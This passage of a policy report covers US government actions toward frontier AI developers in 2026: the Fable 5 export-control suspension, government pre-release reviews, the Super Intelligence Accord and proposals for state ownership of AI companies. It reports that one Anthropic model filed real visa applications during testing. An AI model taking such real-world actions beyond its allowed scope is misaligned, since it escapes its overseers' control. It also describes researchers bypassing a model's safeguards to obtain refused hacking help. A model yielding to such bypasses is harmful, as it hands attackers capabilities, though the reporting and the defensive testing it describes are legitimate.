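Other suppliers have reason to be more cautious. Trade associations for government contractors told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process. An industry source told Nextgov/FCW in April that companies worried about losing work over their public positions, according to Washington Technology's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*. Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk a designation.

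### What changed for the military

The clearest change is in how the Pentagon buys AI. Michael said in May that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" in its classified systems because installing a model there takes a lot of work. He promised this would never happen again. With models from several suppliers installed, the Pentagon can drop one without losing access to AI, so no single developer will have as much influence over the terms as Anthropic had in early 2026.

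There is no public evidence that the refusal stopped a particular operation or weapon. The Pentagon said it did not want the two uses that Anthropic prohibited. The US military later confirmed that it had used advanced AI tools in the conflict with Iran and said that people made the final decisions. Outsiders cannot check that claim. Even if it is true, it is weak evidence that Anthropic changed anything, because Parnell had described keeping people in charge as the department's position during the dispute.

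The written limits have probably weakened. In 2025 the Pentagon was using Claude under terms that prohibited two uses even if they were legal. Since January 2026 Hegseth's policy has required contracts for AI services to allow any lawful use. OpenAI may have secured some limits of its own, and Anthropic's public stand may have made it harder for OpenAI to accept a contract with none. OpenAI's agreement came within hours of the ban and Altman stressed the same two concerns, which makes this plausible, but OpenAI might have asked for those terms anyway.

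On the available evidence, Anthropic's refusal changed who supplied the Pentagon much more than it changed military practice. Anthropic kept its models out of a contract it considered unsafe and made public a disagreement that officials and companies might otherwise have settled in private, but it could not stop the Pentagon from buying similar models on broader terms. Google, OpenAI and xAI could have made the restrictions much harder to avoid by insisting on them too, but each would have had to trust the others not to take the contract.

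## Government power over releases: the Fable 5 suspension and what followed

Anthropic lost some of its customers because of the Pentagon's supply chain risk designation. A government that controls when a developer may sell a model can cut the developer off from all its customers at once, as the US government did to Anthropic in June 2026, three days after the company launched Claude Fable 5. Two weeks later, the government asked OpenAI to hold back a competing model.

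### Thirty days for government testers

On May 21 President Trump postponed signing an executive order on testing frontier models, while executives invited to the ceremony were still travelling to Washington. Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had lobbied him not to sign. On June 2 Trump signed a milder order, which cut the period for voluntary government review from 90 days in the earlier draft to 30, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

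*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) makes the NSA director responsible for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their hacking ability. A developer can let the government test such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom officials help choose. A public launch may come later still. Several agencies had 60 days to design this framework, so it did not exist when the first two disputes arose.

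A White House official later cited the order as proof that developers need no permission to release a model, but its wording is narrower. It prevents officials from treating the section on frontier models as authority for a mandatory licence. It leaves every agency's other legal powers intact, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

The Pentagon, which oversees the NSA, was fighting Anthropic in court at the time. One critic told Fortune (2026) that giving the NSA's director so much discretion could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it was clashing with, such as Anthropic.

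### Three days on sale

Anthropic launched two versions of one model on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an export-control directive, a government order that limits foreign nationals' access to a technology. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to cut off every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Millions of foreign nationals live in the United States, so blocking users abroad would not have been enough. Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, it switched off both models for everyone.

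The rule also affected people who never logged in to Claude, because many businesses build Anthropic's models into their own software. A foreign employee using that software might be using Fable 5 without knowing it. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to trace all such connections. The firm knew of no earlier case in which the US government had used export controls against a particular frontier model.

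The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic later explained, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), that officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed some of the model's safeguards and got it to do security work it would normally refuse. Anthropic tested other models and found that several less capable ones produced the same results, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. If so, the order denied foreigners a capability they could already get from a Chinese company.

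Officials still had some reason to worry. Only the safeguards kept the public from using the full abilities of Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. A small gap in the safeguards could be a sign of a larger one. Anthropic answered that nobody had found a general way round them in thousands of hours of testing, some of it by the US government. It also argued that no developer can make a model impossible to trick, so applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases.

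On the published evidence, the Amazon report justified urgent testing much more clearly than a recall. Most of that evidence comes from Anthropic, though, and officials may have known more than they disclosed. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

### The terms of return

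On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the group included more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set out the terms in a letter seen by Reuters. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the restrictions if the company did not meet its commitments or circumstances changed, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

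Anthropic's own list of commitments was longer and included earlier access for government testers to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, staff to work with those testers, and a significant amount of compute for government testing and research. Some of this extended work that Anthropic had been doing with officials for nearly two years. Early testing is voluntary under the June order, but a company that risks losing its best product if it stops cooperating is no longer free to refuse.

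Fable 5 came back with an extra filter that Anthropic says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, so a fix for what Anthropic considers a minor problem has inconvenienced customers.

Anthropic has since begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for such problems. It would score a bypass on how much it adds to what people can already do with other tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. The Amazon technique would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's comparison is right. The scale could give officials a stated threshold for intervening, though the companies drafting it have an interest in setting that threshold high.

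### A request to OpenAI

OpenAI was preparing GPT-5.6 while Fable 5 was offline. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices asked the company to release the model first to a small set of approved partners, the first time the government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Altman spoke to Lutnick on June 24, and Lutnick wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model.

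The preview began on June 26 with about 20 partners. Quartz (2026) reported that Altman told staff the government was approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI called its participation voluntary but wrote that such a process should not become the "long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them.

Experts from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model, and OpenAI sent staff to Washington to answer their questions. OpenAI launched the model publicly on July 9. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that officials had given OpenAI permission, but a White House official replied, "No such permission is required or granted". That reply is hard to reconcile with Altman's description of the preview, or with Lutnick's wish to see the model approved.

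Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the result "a backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said it had "no consistent rules or firm boundaries" (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*).

OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, went through the finished framework after the company had already chosen to slow down. After the Hugging Face breach in July, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back one large training run until August 28. In early August it announced that it would delay Astra's release because of the model's hacking abilities. In Axios's *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official said OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration.

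Altman confirmed that officials had reviewed Astra. He said the review was voluntary but added, "we of course did it" (Axios, *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*). OpenAI released the model to a limited group on September 3 and promised wider access within days, while limiting its strongest hacking abilities to selected testers.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 | GPT-6 Astra |
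|---|---|---|---|
| Who imposed the limit | The Commerce Department | OpenAI, at the White House's request | OpenAI, under its own safety framework |
| Stage | Three days after launch | Before launch | Before launch |
| Who could use the model meanwhile | At first nobody outside the government's control of access; from June 26, approved US organisations could use Mythos 5 | About 20 approved partners at first | OpenAI and its testers |
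| How long it lasted | 19 days for Fable 5 | 13 days | About four weeks from the announcement to the first release |

### Whether officials treated the companies alike

Officials made similar demands of both developers. Each time, they responded to the model's hacking ability, had the same centre test the model, and let selected organisations use it first. Both episodes ended within three weeks.

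Timing helps explain why officials issued a directive to Anthropic but only a request to OpenAI. Fable 5 was already on sale when they learned about the bypass, so they could no longer ask Anthropic to delay the launch. OpenAI had also seen what happened to Anthropic, which gave it a strong reason to agree. Politico reported that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to Bove. If those requests came before the directive, Anthropic had the same chance as OpenAI to comply voluntarily and refused.

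OpenAI had been working with officials on GPT-5.6 since before the Fable suspension, but Anthropic had also given the government its model to test before launch. The treatment of GPT-5.5 is harder to reconcile with the suspension. By Anthropic's account, GPT-5.5 could do everything in the Amazon report without anyone bypassing its safeguards, yet officials left it on sale. They could reply that GPT-5.5 had no Mythos-level abilities behind its safeguards, so even a larger gap in them would expose less. That reply is reasonable, but officials did not make it publicly at the time, and Anthropic received only verbal evidence at first.

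Other parts of the government continued to treat Anthropic worse than OpenAI. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) noted that the Pentagon affirmed its ban on Mythos on the day OpenAI began releasing Astra. That ban came from the dispute over military use and does not show that the Commerce Department was biased, but Anthropic had to face a second dispute with Washington while the first was unresolved.

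### What the delays cost

It is unclear how much revenue the two companies lost. Anthropic lost more time, as well as a product that customers had already begun to use. Businesses that had connected their systems to Fable 5 had to switch models over a weekend. OpenAI disappointed people who were waiting, but it did not have to withdraw anything they were using. It had planned two more weeks of human testing before the full launch, so the government's request may have delayed it very little.

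OpenAI gained less from Fable 5's suspension than it might have, because officials also delayed GPT-5.6, which went on general sale eight days after Fable 5 returned. That delay is the best evidence against the idea that the administration used the suspension to help OpenAI. Developers whose models officials did not restrict, including the Chinese companies that publish their models' weights, had a clearer opportunity to benefit.

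The directive could also have slowed Anthropic's research, because it covered the company's foreign employees. In the 2013 race model, a developer's safety level depends on its lead. If Anthropic had been 60 days ahead of a rival, a complete 19-day halt in research would have removed almost a third of that lead. The safety level it could maintain without falling behind would have dropped by the same proportion, unless the remaining lead was still long enough for complete safety. The real effect on research was probably much smaller, because Anthropic could keep developing other models.

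The suspension also created longer-term uncertainty. Anthropic had recently filed for a stock market listing, after investors valued it at $965 billion in May, and buyers of its shares now had to consider that the government could switch off its main product again. Sobhan reported that some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to secure its own AI. That concern affects every American developer, including those that have had no trouble with Washington.

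### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On September 29, Trump and executives from several AI developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety standards. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new official name for AI in general (TechSpot, *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*, 2026), so the Accord is not limited to systems far more capable than people.

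Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the Accord. Trump called it "morally binding", which in practice means nobody can enforce it in court. It provides for four layers of controls and audits and leaves room for Congress to turn them into law later, according to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

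The Accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on the following deadlines.

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
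| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors check whether the company is keeping its promises |

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) pointed out that the promises remain voluntary and set no date by which the auditors must finish. A company could meet the deadline by hiring an auditor on 31 December. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published safety frameworks, so apart from the audit, the new commitments probably require the least extra work from them.

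The task force, which the administration calls the Super Intelligence Force, adopted its charter on October 15. It then had 120 days, until February 12, 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. At the first meeting, its leaders commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biological risks, and "model control and accountability". They discussed no new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). By early December, about 50 days in, the Force's main public result was the list of deadlines.

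Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the Force. One of his three vice chairs is Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's case against Anthropic. Michael is also responsible for building the system that developers, including Anthropic, will use to warn the government about breaches and other incidents.

The Force's first action also concerned Anthropic. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reported that one of the company's models had submitted visa applications during testing. Filing real applications during a test is a fair reason for a warning, and the Force's leaders responded by warning all developers, including Anthropic's competitors, that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action".

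### Common rules or good relations

Supporters of government review can argue that it keeps careful developers from losing ground to less careful rivals. A company that gives officials 30 days to test a model falls a month behind a rival that does not, unless both are required to wait. Anthropic's promise to match its competitors' precautions applies only when it has evidence that they have contained the risk, and outside audits could provide some of that evidence. This may be why Anthropic wants strong rules "applied equally across frontier model developers", even after its experience in June.

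The current arrangements only partly fit this description. Amazon and Microsoft have not signed the Accord, and neither has any foreign developer. A signatory that ignores its promises faces embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger, but no stated penalty. Delaying every leading American model by a month would also give Chinese developers a month to catch up. Good tests could justify that delay, but they may not need the full 30 days.

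The less favourable interpretation is that officials with wide discretion reward companies that stay close to them. Lobbying in May weakened the June order before Trump signed it. The White House has not published the review framework and does not plan to. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) called for its release in September, arguing that Congress needs it to write laws on frontier AI and the public needs it to oversee the government. A developer that gets a slow review cannot compare its treatment with a rival's, and the June order gives it no right to sue.

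No one has shown that officials delayed a model to help a competitor. OpenAI had better relations with the administration than Anthropic did and still had to wait to release GPT-5.6. But officials' discretion over releases can change how companies behave even if officials use it honestly. After June, every developer knew that the government could withdraw a product within hours, and that a phone call to Lutnick might matter. A safety-focused developer has more to fear than most because it is more likely to publicise dangers in its own models or object to how the government uses them. Either can irritate the officials who decide when it can release its next model.

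A law with published criteria and a right of appeal would remove much of this pressure while still letting the government stop a dangerous release. Altman told Axios that he had expected Congress to create a basic framework after he testified in 2023, but that it had not.

Dates would be the most useful evidence for judging between these accounts. If the government published when it received each model, when it finished testing and how the model scored, outsiders could check whether how long a review took depended on the model's abilities or on its developer's relations with officials, though they would need more cases than 2026 has provided. Officials could publish the dates and general reasons without revealing the classified tests.

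It would be easier to judge the charge of favouritism if researchers found a comparable bypass in a model as capable as Mythos 5 from a company on good terms with the White House. The charge would be much weaker if the Commerce Department again ordered a suspension, and somewhat stronger if officials settled the matter with a private call. The audits may offer another comparison in 2027 if the auditors find similar failures at two companies and the public learns how the government responded to each.

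## States as shareholders in AI companies

If a government owned shares in an AI company, the officials who decide when that company may release its models would have another reason to favour it. OpenAI offered the US government a stake in the summer of 2026, while the White House was still reviewing GPT-5.6. By then, foreign states, especially in the Persian Gulf, had been buying stakes in American developers for at least two years.

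### Anthropic and Gulf money

In 2024, the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX was selling its shares in Anthropic. Anthropic declined Saudi money on national security grounds, according to a CNBC report later summarised by The American Bazaar. But a subsidiary of Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund, bought about $500 million of the shares.

In July 2025 Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, told staff in a Slack message that the company would now seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. The message leaked, and WIRED's *Leaked Memo Anthropic CEO Says the Company Will Pursue Gulf State Investments* quotes much of it. Amodei estimated that the Middle East had "easily $100B or more" to invest, and thought Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without some of that money. He disliked the prospect of enriching "dictators" but did not think a company could avoid ever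 benefiting bad people.

He also distinguished between owning shares and controlling infrastructure. Anthropic had opposed large data centres in the Gulf and sales of Nvidia's H20 chips to China because authoritarian governments could use advanced AI to dominate militarily or pressure democracies. A "purely financial investment" would give Gulf rulers a share of the profits without giving them chips or models.

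The rest of his argument describes a collective-action problem, in which each company gains by doing something that all of them might be better off without. Anthropic had wanted a ban on big data centres in the region because, without one, companies would profit from getting "deeper and deeper in bed with the Middle East". No ban came, OpenAI planned a data centre in Abu Dhabi, and by Amodei's account most competitors were willing to do their largest training runs in the Gulf. If Anthropic alone stayed away, it would fall behind without stopping anyone else. Amodei thought it was consistent for a company to support a ban for everyone and, if the ban failed, reluctantly do what the others were doing.

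The position is consistent, but it sets no obvious limit, because a company could use it to defend any practice its competitors have adopted. Anthropic reasoned similarly seven months later, when it gave up its unconditional promise to pause. The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* contrasts the memo with Amodei's earlier view that democracies must set the terms on which powerful AI arrives. He can still hold that view, but he will probably find it harder to persuade others with Gulf states among Anthropic's shareholders.

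The Qatar Investment Authority joined Anthropic's $13 billion funding round in September 2025, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi state fund, co-led its $30 billion round in February 2026. MGX had also joined OpenAI's $6.6 billion round in October 2024 and backed Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion data centre project. Both funds took part in xAI's $20 billion round in January 2026, to which Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company, contributed $3 billion. Apart from Humain's contribution, these figures are totals for all investors, so they can't be used to calculate how much of each developer the Gulf states own.

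### Influence without votes

An investor without votes can still influence a company that expects to need more money. In the memo, Amodei acknowledged that the implicit promise of future investment could give Gulf states "some soft power", and worried that Anthropic might not get the largest sums without agreeing to other things, such as data centres. He proposed to find out how much the company could raise without such conditions, which he thought was "likely still many billions", and then "hold firm if they ask".

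A company can resist a state investor most easily before its spending plans depend on the next investment. A fund would not have to make threats, because managers who know it wants a data centre may soften their opposition to one before they next ask for money. Outsiders would have trouble detecting this, and no public evidence shows that a Gulf fund has changed a policy at Anthropic. If Anthropic stopped objecting to large training clusters in the region shortly before a Gulf fund made a big new investment, that would be stronger evidence of influence.

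Anthropic now depends less on any one investor. It sold shares to the public in November 2026, and *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that it expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a simultaneous private sale to seven technology companies, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft. The money more than covers the $70.7 billion of commitments that fall due in the 12 months after September. But Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $900 billion in all, mostly on compute, so it may need large investors again if its revenue is lower than expected.

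Contracts can give an investor more power than shares do. Several of Anthropic's suppliers own non-voting shares, and their contracts also govern when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it does not pay its rent. Zinner notes that these rights do not show that any supplier has pressured the company. A Gulf state that housed a developer's chips would have similar power over it, and could also cut off the electricity or seize the hardware. Amodei's distinction between shares and data centres is therefore reasonable, but selling shares to a Gulf state risks making it harder to refuse to put data centres there.

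### Proposals for American public ownership

Altman first suggested a government stake to President Trump in early 2025, according to NOTUS reporting cited in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026). In April 2026, OpenAI formally proposed a public wealth fund that would give citizens a share of the growth from AI. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Altman has also spoken to Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, about how their plans overlap.

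Sanders wants a much larger public stake than Altman does. In early June he announced a bill to put half the stock of the largest AI companies into a public fund. On June 5 Trump told reporters that the companies could give "pieces" of themselves to the public and called the idea a "partnership in this revolution". Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms* reports that Vice President JD Vance later said Trump preferred "pre-distribution" to handing out cash. Pre-distribution means giving people assets early, so that they own part of the gains instead of relying on later payments.

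At the start of July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI might give the US government a 5% stake. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* puts the range at 1% to 5%. OpenAI would donate the shares, so taxpayers would avoid the risk they would have borne under the loan guarantees it discussed in 2025. It also wants other laboratories to give similar stakes, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*. Anthropic was "sitting it out" in June, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026), although the company had suggested national wealth funds with stakes in AI.

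| | Size | Votes | Board seats | How the government gets the shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's proposal | About 5%, possibly less | No published terms | No published terms | Companies donate them |
| Trump's remarks | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Companies agree to hand them over |
| Sanders's bill | 50% | Yes | Equal seats in the plan he announced | A one-time tax that companies pay in stock |

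Sanders's tax would apply to companies with at least $200 million in annual AI sales and fall due 90 days after the bill became law. The bill's summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, describes a seven-member commission that would run the fund. The president would nominate the members from a list provided by Congress, and the Senate would have to confirm them. No more than four could belong to one party, and one would have to be an expert in AI safety. The commission could use its votes to block decisions it thought would harm the public.

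*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and proposes paying out 5% of its value each year. That is $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each American. But fast-growing technology companies seldom pay large dividends, so the fund might have to sell shares to make the payments. If it sold 5% of its holdings every year and prices stayed the same, its stake in the companies would fall from 50% to about 30% in ten years. Commissioners who wanted to preserve the fund's voting power without cutting the payments would have to press the companies for cash, which could conflict with asking them to spend more on safety or delay a product.

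Apparently, none of these plans had led to a transfer of shares by early December 2026. Hale (2026) reported in *'It would make 'em rich'* that Trump was still exploring the idea in late June. The talks with OpenAI were very preliminary in July, and it is unclear whether they have continued. The government took its 9.9% stake in Intel under an existing law, the CHIPS Act, but a deal with AI developers would probably need a new act of Congress, according to Axios. Sanders's bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, according to Roll Call (2026). If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, he will have to reintroduce it.

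### When the regulator owns shares

A government that owns part of a developer and also decides when models may be released has a conflict of interest. The conflict is worse if the government owns shares in only one of several competitors, as it would if other laboratories did not match OpenAI's donation.

Suppose two laboratories, A and B, are each about to release a model. If officials delay one laboratory's release, that laboratory loses $10 billion in value. Some of its customers switch to its rival, which gains $6 billion, and the other $4 billion is lost. The table shows how each delay would change the value of the government's shares.

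| Government's holdings | It delays A | It delays B |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of A, nothing in B | Loses $500 million | Gains $300 million |
| 5% of each | Loses $200 million | Loses $200 million |
| 50% of each | Loses $2 billion | Loses $2 billion |

With a stake only in A, the government is $800 million better off if it delays B instead of A. Officials might then look harder for faults in B's model or accept weaker evidence that A's is safe. If the government owns 5% of both, the rival's $6 billion gain offsets part of the delayed company's loss. Delaying either company then costs the government $200 million, so it has no financial reason to prefer A.

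A government with equal stakes in two laboratories still has a financial reason to approve both their models too soon. If officials delayed both models, neither laboratory could win customers from the other. If each laboratory then lost $4 billion, a government with 5% of each would lose $400 million, and one with half of each would lose $4 billion. Sanders's fund would treat large companies more equally than OpenAI's donation alone would, but it would also give the government ten times as much to lose from delays as 5% stakes would. The bill partly compensates for this by requiring the commissioners to promote public safety as well as the fund's solvency.

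The government also would not own an equal share of every company. A young developer with less than $200 million in sales would not owe Sanders's tax, so the government would own none of it and might profit when officials held back its model. Safe Superintelligence, for example, could be in that position when it first sought to release a product. Even equal percentage stakes would leave some bias between companies of different sizes, since delaying the larger company's model would usually destroy more value.

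The government's political incentive could easily be stronger than its financial one. Even the larger sums are small compared with the federal budget, and corporation tax already gives the government an interest in companies' profits. A president may care more about how the stake looks than about the money. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* reports that Trump said in June he "should be a stockbroker", pointing to the Intel deal. OpenAI's shares might also go into accounts for American families, so a delay that lowered the share price could annoy millions of voters.

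OpenAI would benefit from officials' goodwill whatever the government did with the shares. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the proposal looked like a "political move" to gain favour with the administration. The timing supports this suspicion, because news of the offer came a week before the government let OpenAI release GPT-5.6 to everyone. But Altman had raised the idea well over a year earlier, so he did not invent it to speed up that review. He could answer the suspicion by donating the shares to a fund that is independent of the president, has no voting rights and has no contact with the officials who test models. Published review dates would let outsiders check whether OpenAI's reviews became shorter after the donation.

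### A common owner

Public ownership could also make a race less dangerous. In the 2013 race model, a team takes more risks if it minds losing to its rival. A fund with an equal share in every leading American laboratory would care much less about which one won, so it would have little reason to let any of them cut precautions to beat another. The laboratories' managers might still want to win, but a fund with half the votes in each laboratory could tell them all to wait.

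The American Action Forum, a conservative think tank, objects that Sanders's plan would put government representatives with the same goals on the boards of the whole industry. US competition law bars one person from being a director of two rival companies, because that person could help them coordinate. The bill forbids the commission to coordinate the companies' competitive conduct, but the American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this. If a joint pause counts as competitive conduct, the commission could have enough votes to stop several dangerous training runs but no right to stop them together. Congress would do better to explicitly allow coordination on safety and keep the ban on coordinating over prices and customers.

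Foreign laboratories would remain outside the fund. A common owner could give the American companies room to slow down by easing competition among them, but officials could still use the fund's votes to speed them all up if they thought a Chinese developer was close behind.

### Public laboratories and Sacks's objection

The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders would go further if private investors abandoned the industry. Their *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) argues that frontier models lose their value within months, that competitors offer similar ones, and that open models cost users far less. If the companies failed for these reasons, the government could take them over and keep their research teams together.

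Schneier and Nathan Sanders would split the companies in two. A public agency like a national laboratory would develop the models, and regulated utilities would run the data centres, as they do water and electricity. Researchers would earn civil service salaries. Congress would supervise the work, which would aim at useful public services instead of AGI. Laboratories would no longer need to duplicate one another's enormous training runs. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already have public AI laboratories, though none of these countries runs one of the world's leading developers.

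The plan would remove the shareholder's reason to rush a release, since an agency would have no share price to protect. But the government would then be judging its own models, a more direct conflict of interest than a 5% stake in somebody else's. A president who wanted a success before an election could pressure both the developer and the reviewer. Civil service pay could also drive away the researchers the plan is meant to keep together.

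Investors have not rejected Anthropic so far. Its shares closed at $88.91 on November 20, above the offer price of $83. Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1, more on “Mo’ Money & Mo’ Problems”*, expects OpenAI to list its shares in 2027, when it is likely to face the same test. Schneier and Nathan Sanders wrote in August, when sentiment about AI shares was worse, and their plan depends on a collapse that may not happen.

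David Sacks opposes even partial public ownership. He said he could "almost support" Senator Sanders's proposal as a "stupidity tax" on executives who had frightened the public with talk of mass job losses, but he warned that it would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" already in progress. Ma reports that Sacks fears a government-controlled AI could watch Americans, rewrite history and make benefits conditional on approved behaviour. Axios attributes Sacks's position mostly to his libertarian views and his worry about what Democrats might do with the shares.

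This argument is much stronger against a government agency, or a fund with half the votes, than against a small donated stake with no votes. A government also does not need shares to misuse AI. The Pentagon owned no part of Anthropic when it threatened the company's business to try to remove Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance of Americans. Barring the state from owning shares would not prevent that kind of pressure, so anyone who shares Sacks's fear should also want legal limits on surveillance.

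### What Anthropic's trust could prevent

A safety-focused developer can sell shares to a state without giving it much formal control. Anthropic has separated ownership from voting power more thoroughly than most companies (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The table omits one class of stock that matters little here.

| Class of stock | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Power |
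|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the co-founders, among others | Yes | 49.9% of the general shareholder vote |
| F (one share) | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | No | 50.1% of the general shareholder vote |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | No vote on general matters |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects four of the seven directors |

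The general vote elects the other three directors, so the founders can choose them even if every public shareholder objects. Amazon, Google and Anthropic's charitable fund hold about a third of the company in Class N shares, which carry no general vote. A state that owned 5% of Anthropic in ordinary Class A shares would have roughly 4% of the general vote and could not elect a director. If Anthropic sold the state Class N shares instead, the state would have none. DeepSeek's founder has similarly put nearly all his state investors' money into a partnership without votes.

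The arrangement might even limit the influence Sanders's bill would give his fund. Half the Class A shares would give the fund about 25% of the general vote, well short of the founders' 50.1%. The tax is meant to take half of each kind of stock, but it is unclear how it would apply to the single shares held by the founders and the trust. Congress, unlike an ordinary shareholder, could settle the question by overriding the company's charter.

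The trust adds protection because its trustees choose their own successors and so do not depend on shareholders for their positions. Anthropic says the arrangements are also meant to keep trustees free of any financial interest in the company. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post, loops (2026) found that the trust must receive advance notice of some actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. If a state shareholder persuaded managers to hand over such a model, the trustees could try to stop the transfer through the directors they elected.

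That protection has gaps. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the company's stock market filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. A state that wanted to remove the trust would need their help, which they might give if the company were short of money. The founders' special share also lapses if, for 90 days, fewer than three founders remain in the company that holds it. A large Class A shareholder would then have more say over the three seats the trust does not fill.

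Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety. Its chair, Neil Shah, runs a global health organisation. Among the other trustees, Ben Bernanke used to head the Federal Reserve, Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank, and the physicist Christopher Stubbs belongs to a group that advises the US government on security. These trustees may be good at recognising a foreign government's attempt to gain influence, but it is less certain that they would resist a US government request backed by a plausible national security reason.

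The trust also could not have prevented the US government's toughest measures against Anthropic in 2026. The Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk and the Commerce Department made it withdraw Fable 5, and neither needed to own shares to do so. A Gulf fund has no such powers over an American company and must rely mainly on its votes, its contracts and the promise of more money. The trust and the founders' share remove most of the value of those votes, so they protect Anthropic better against pressure from Abu Dhabi than against pressure from the US government.

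## Joining or funding a national programme

An AI company can support a state without selling it shares, by lending it staff, supplying models, or giving money and compute. In this way, Anthropic and OpenAI have each backed the Genesis Mission, a US government programme that uses AI to speed up science, and the Alignment Project, a British government programme that funds research on making AI behave as people intend.

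### The aims of the Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on November 24, 2025. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), describes a race for "global technology dominance" in AI and calls for an effort comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project.

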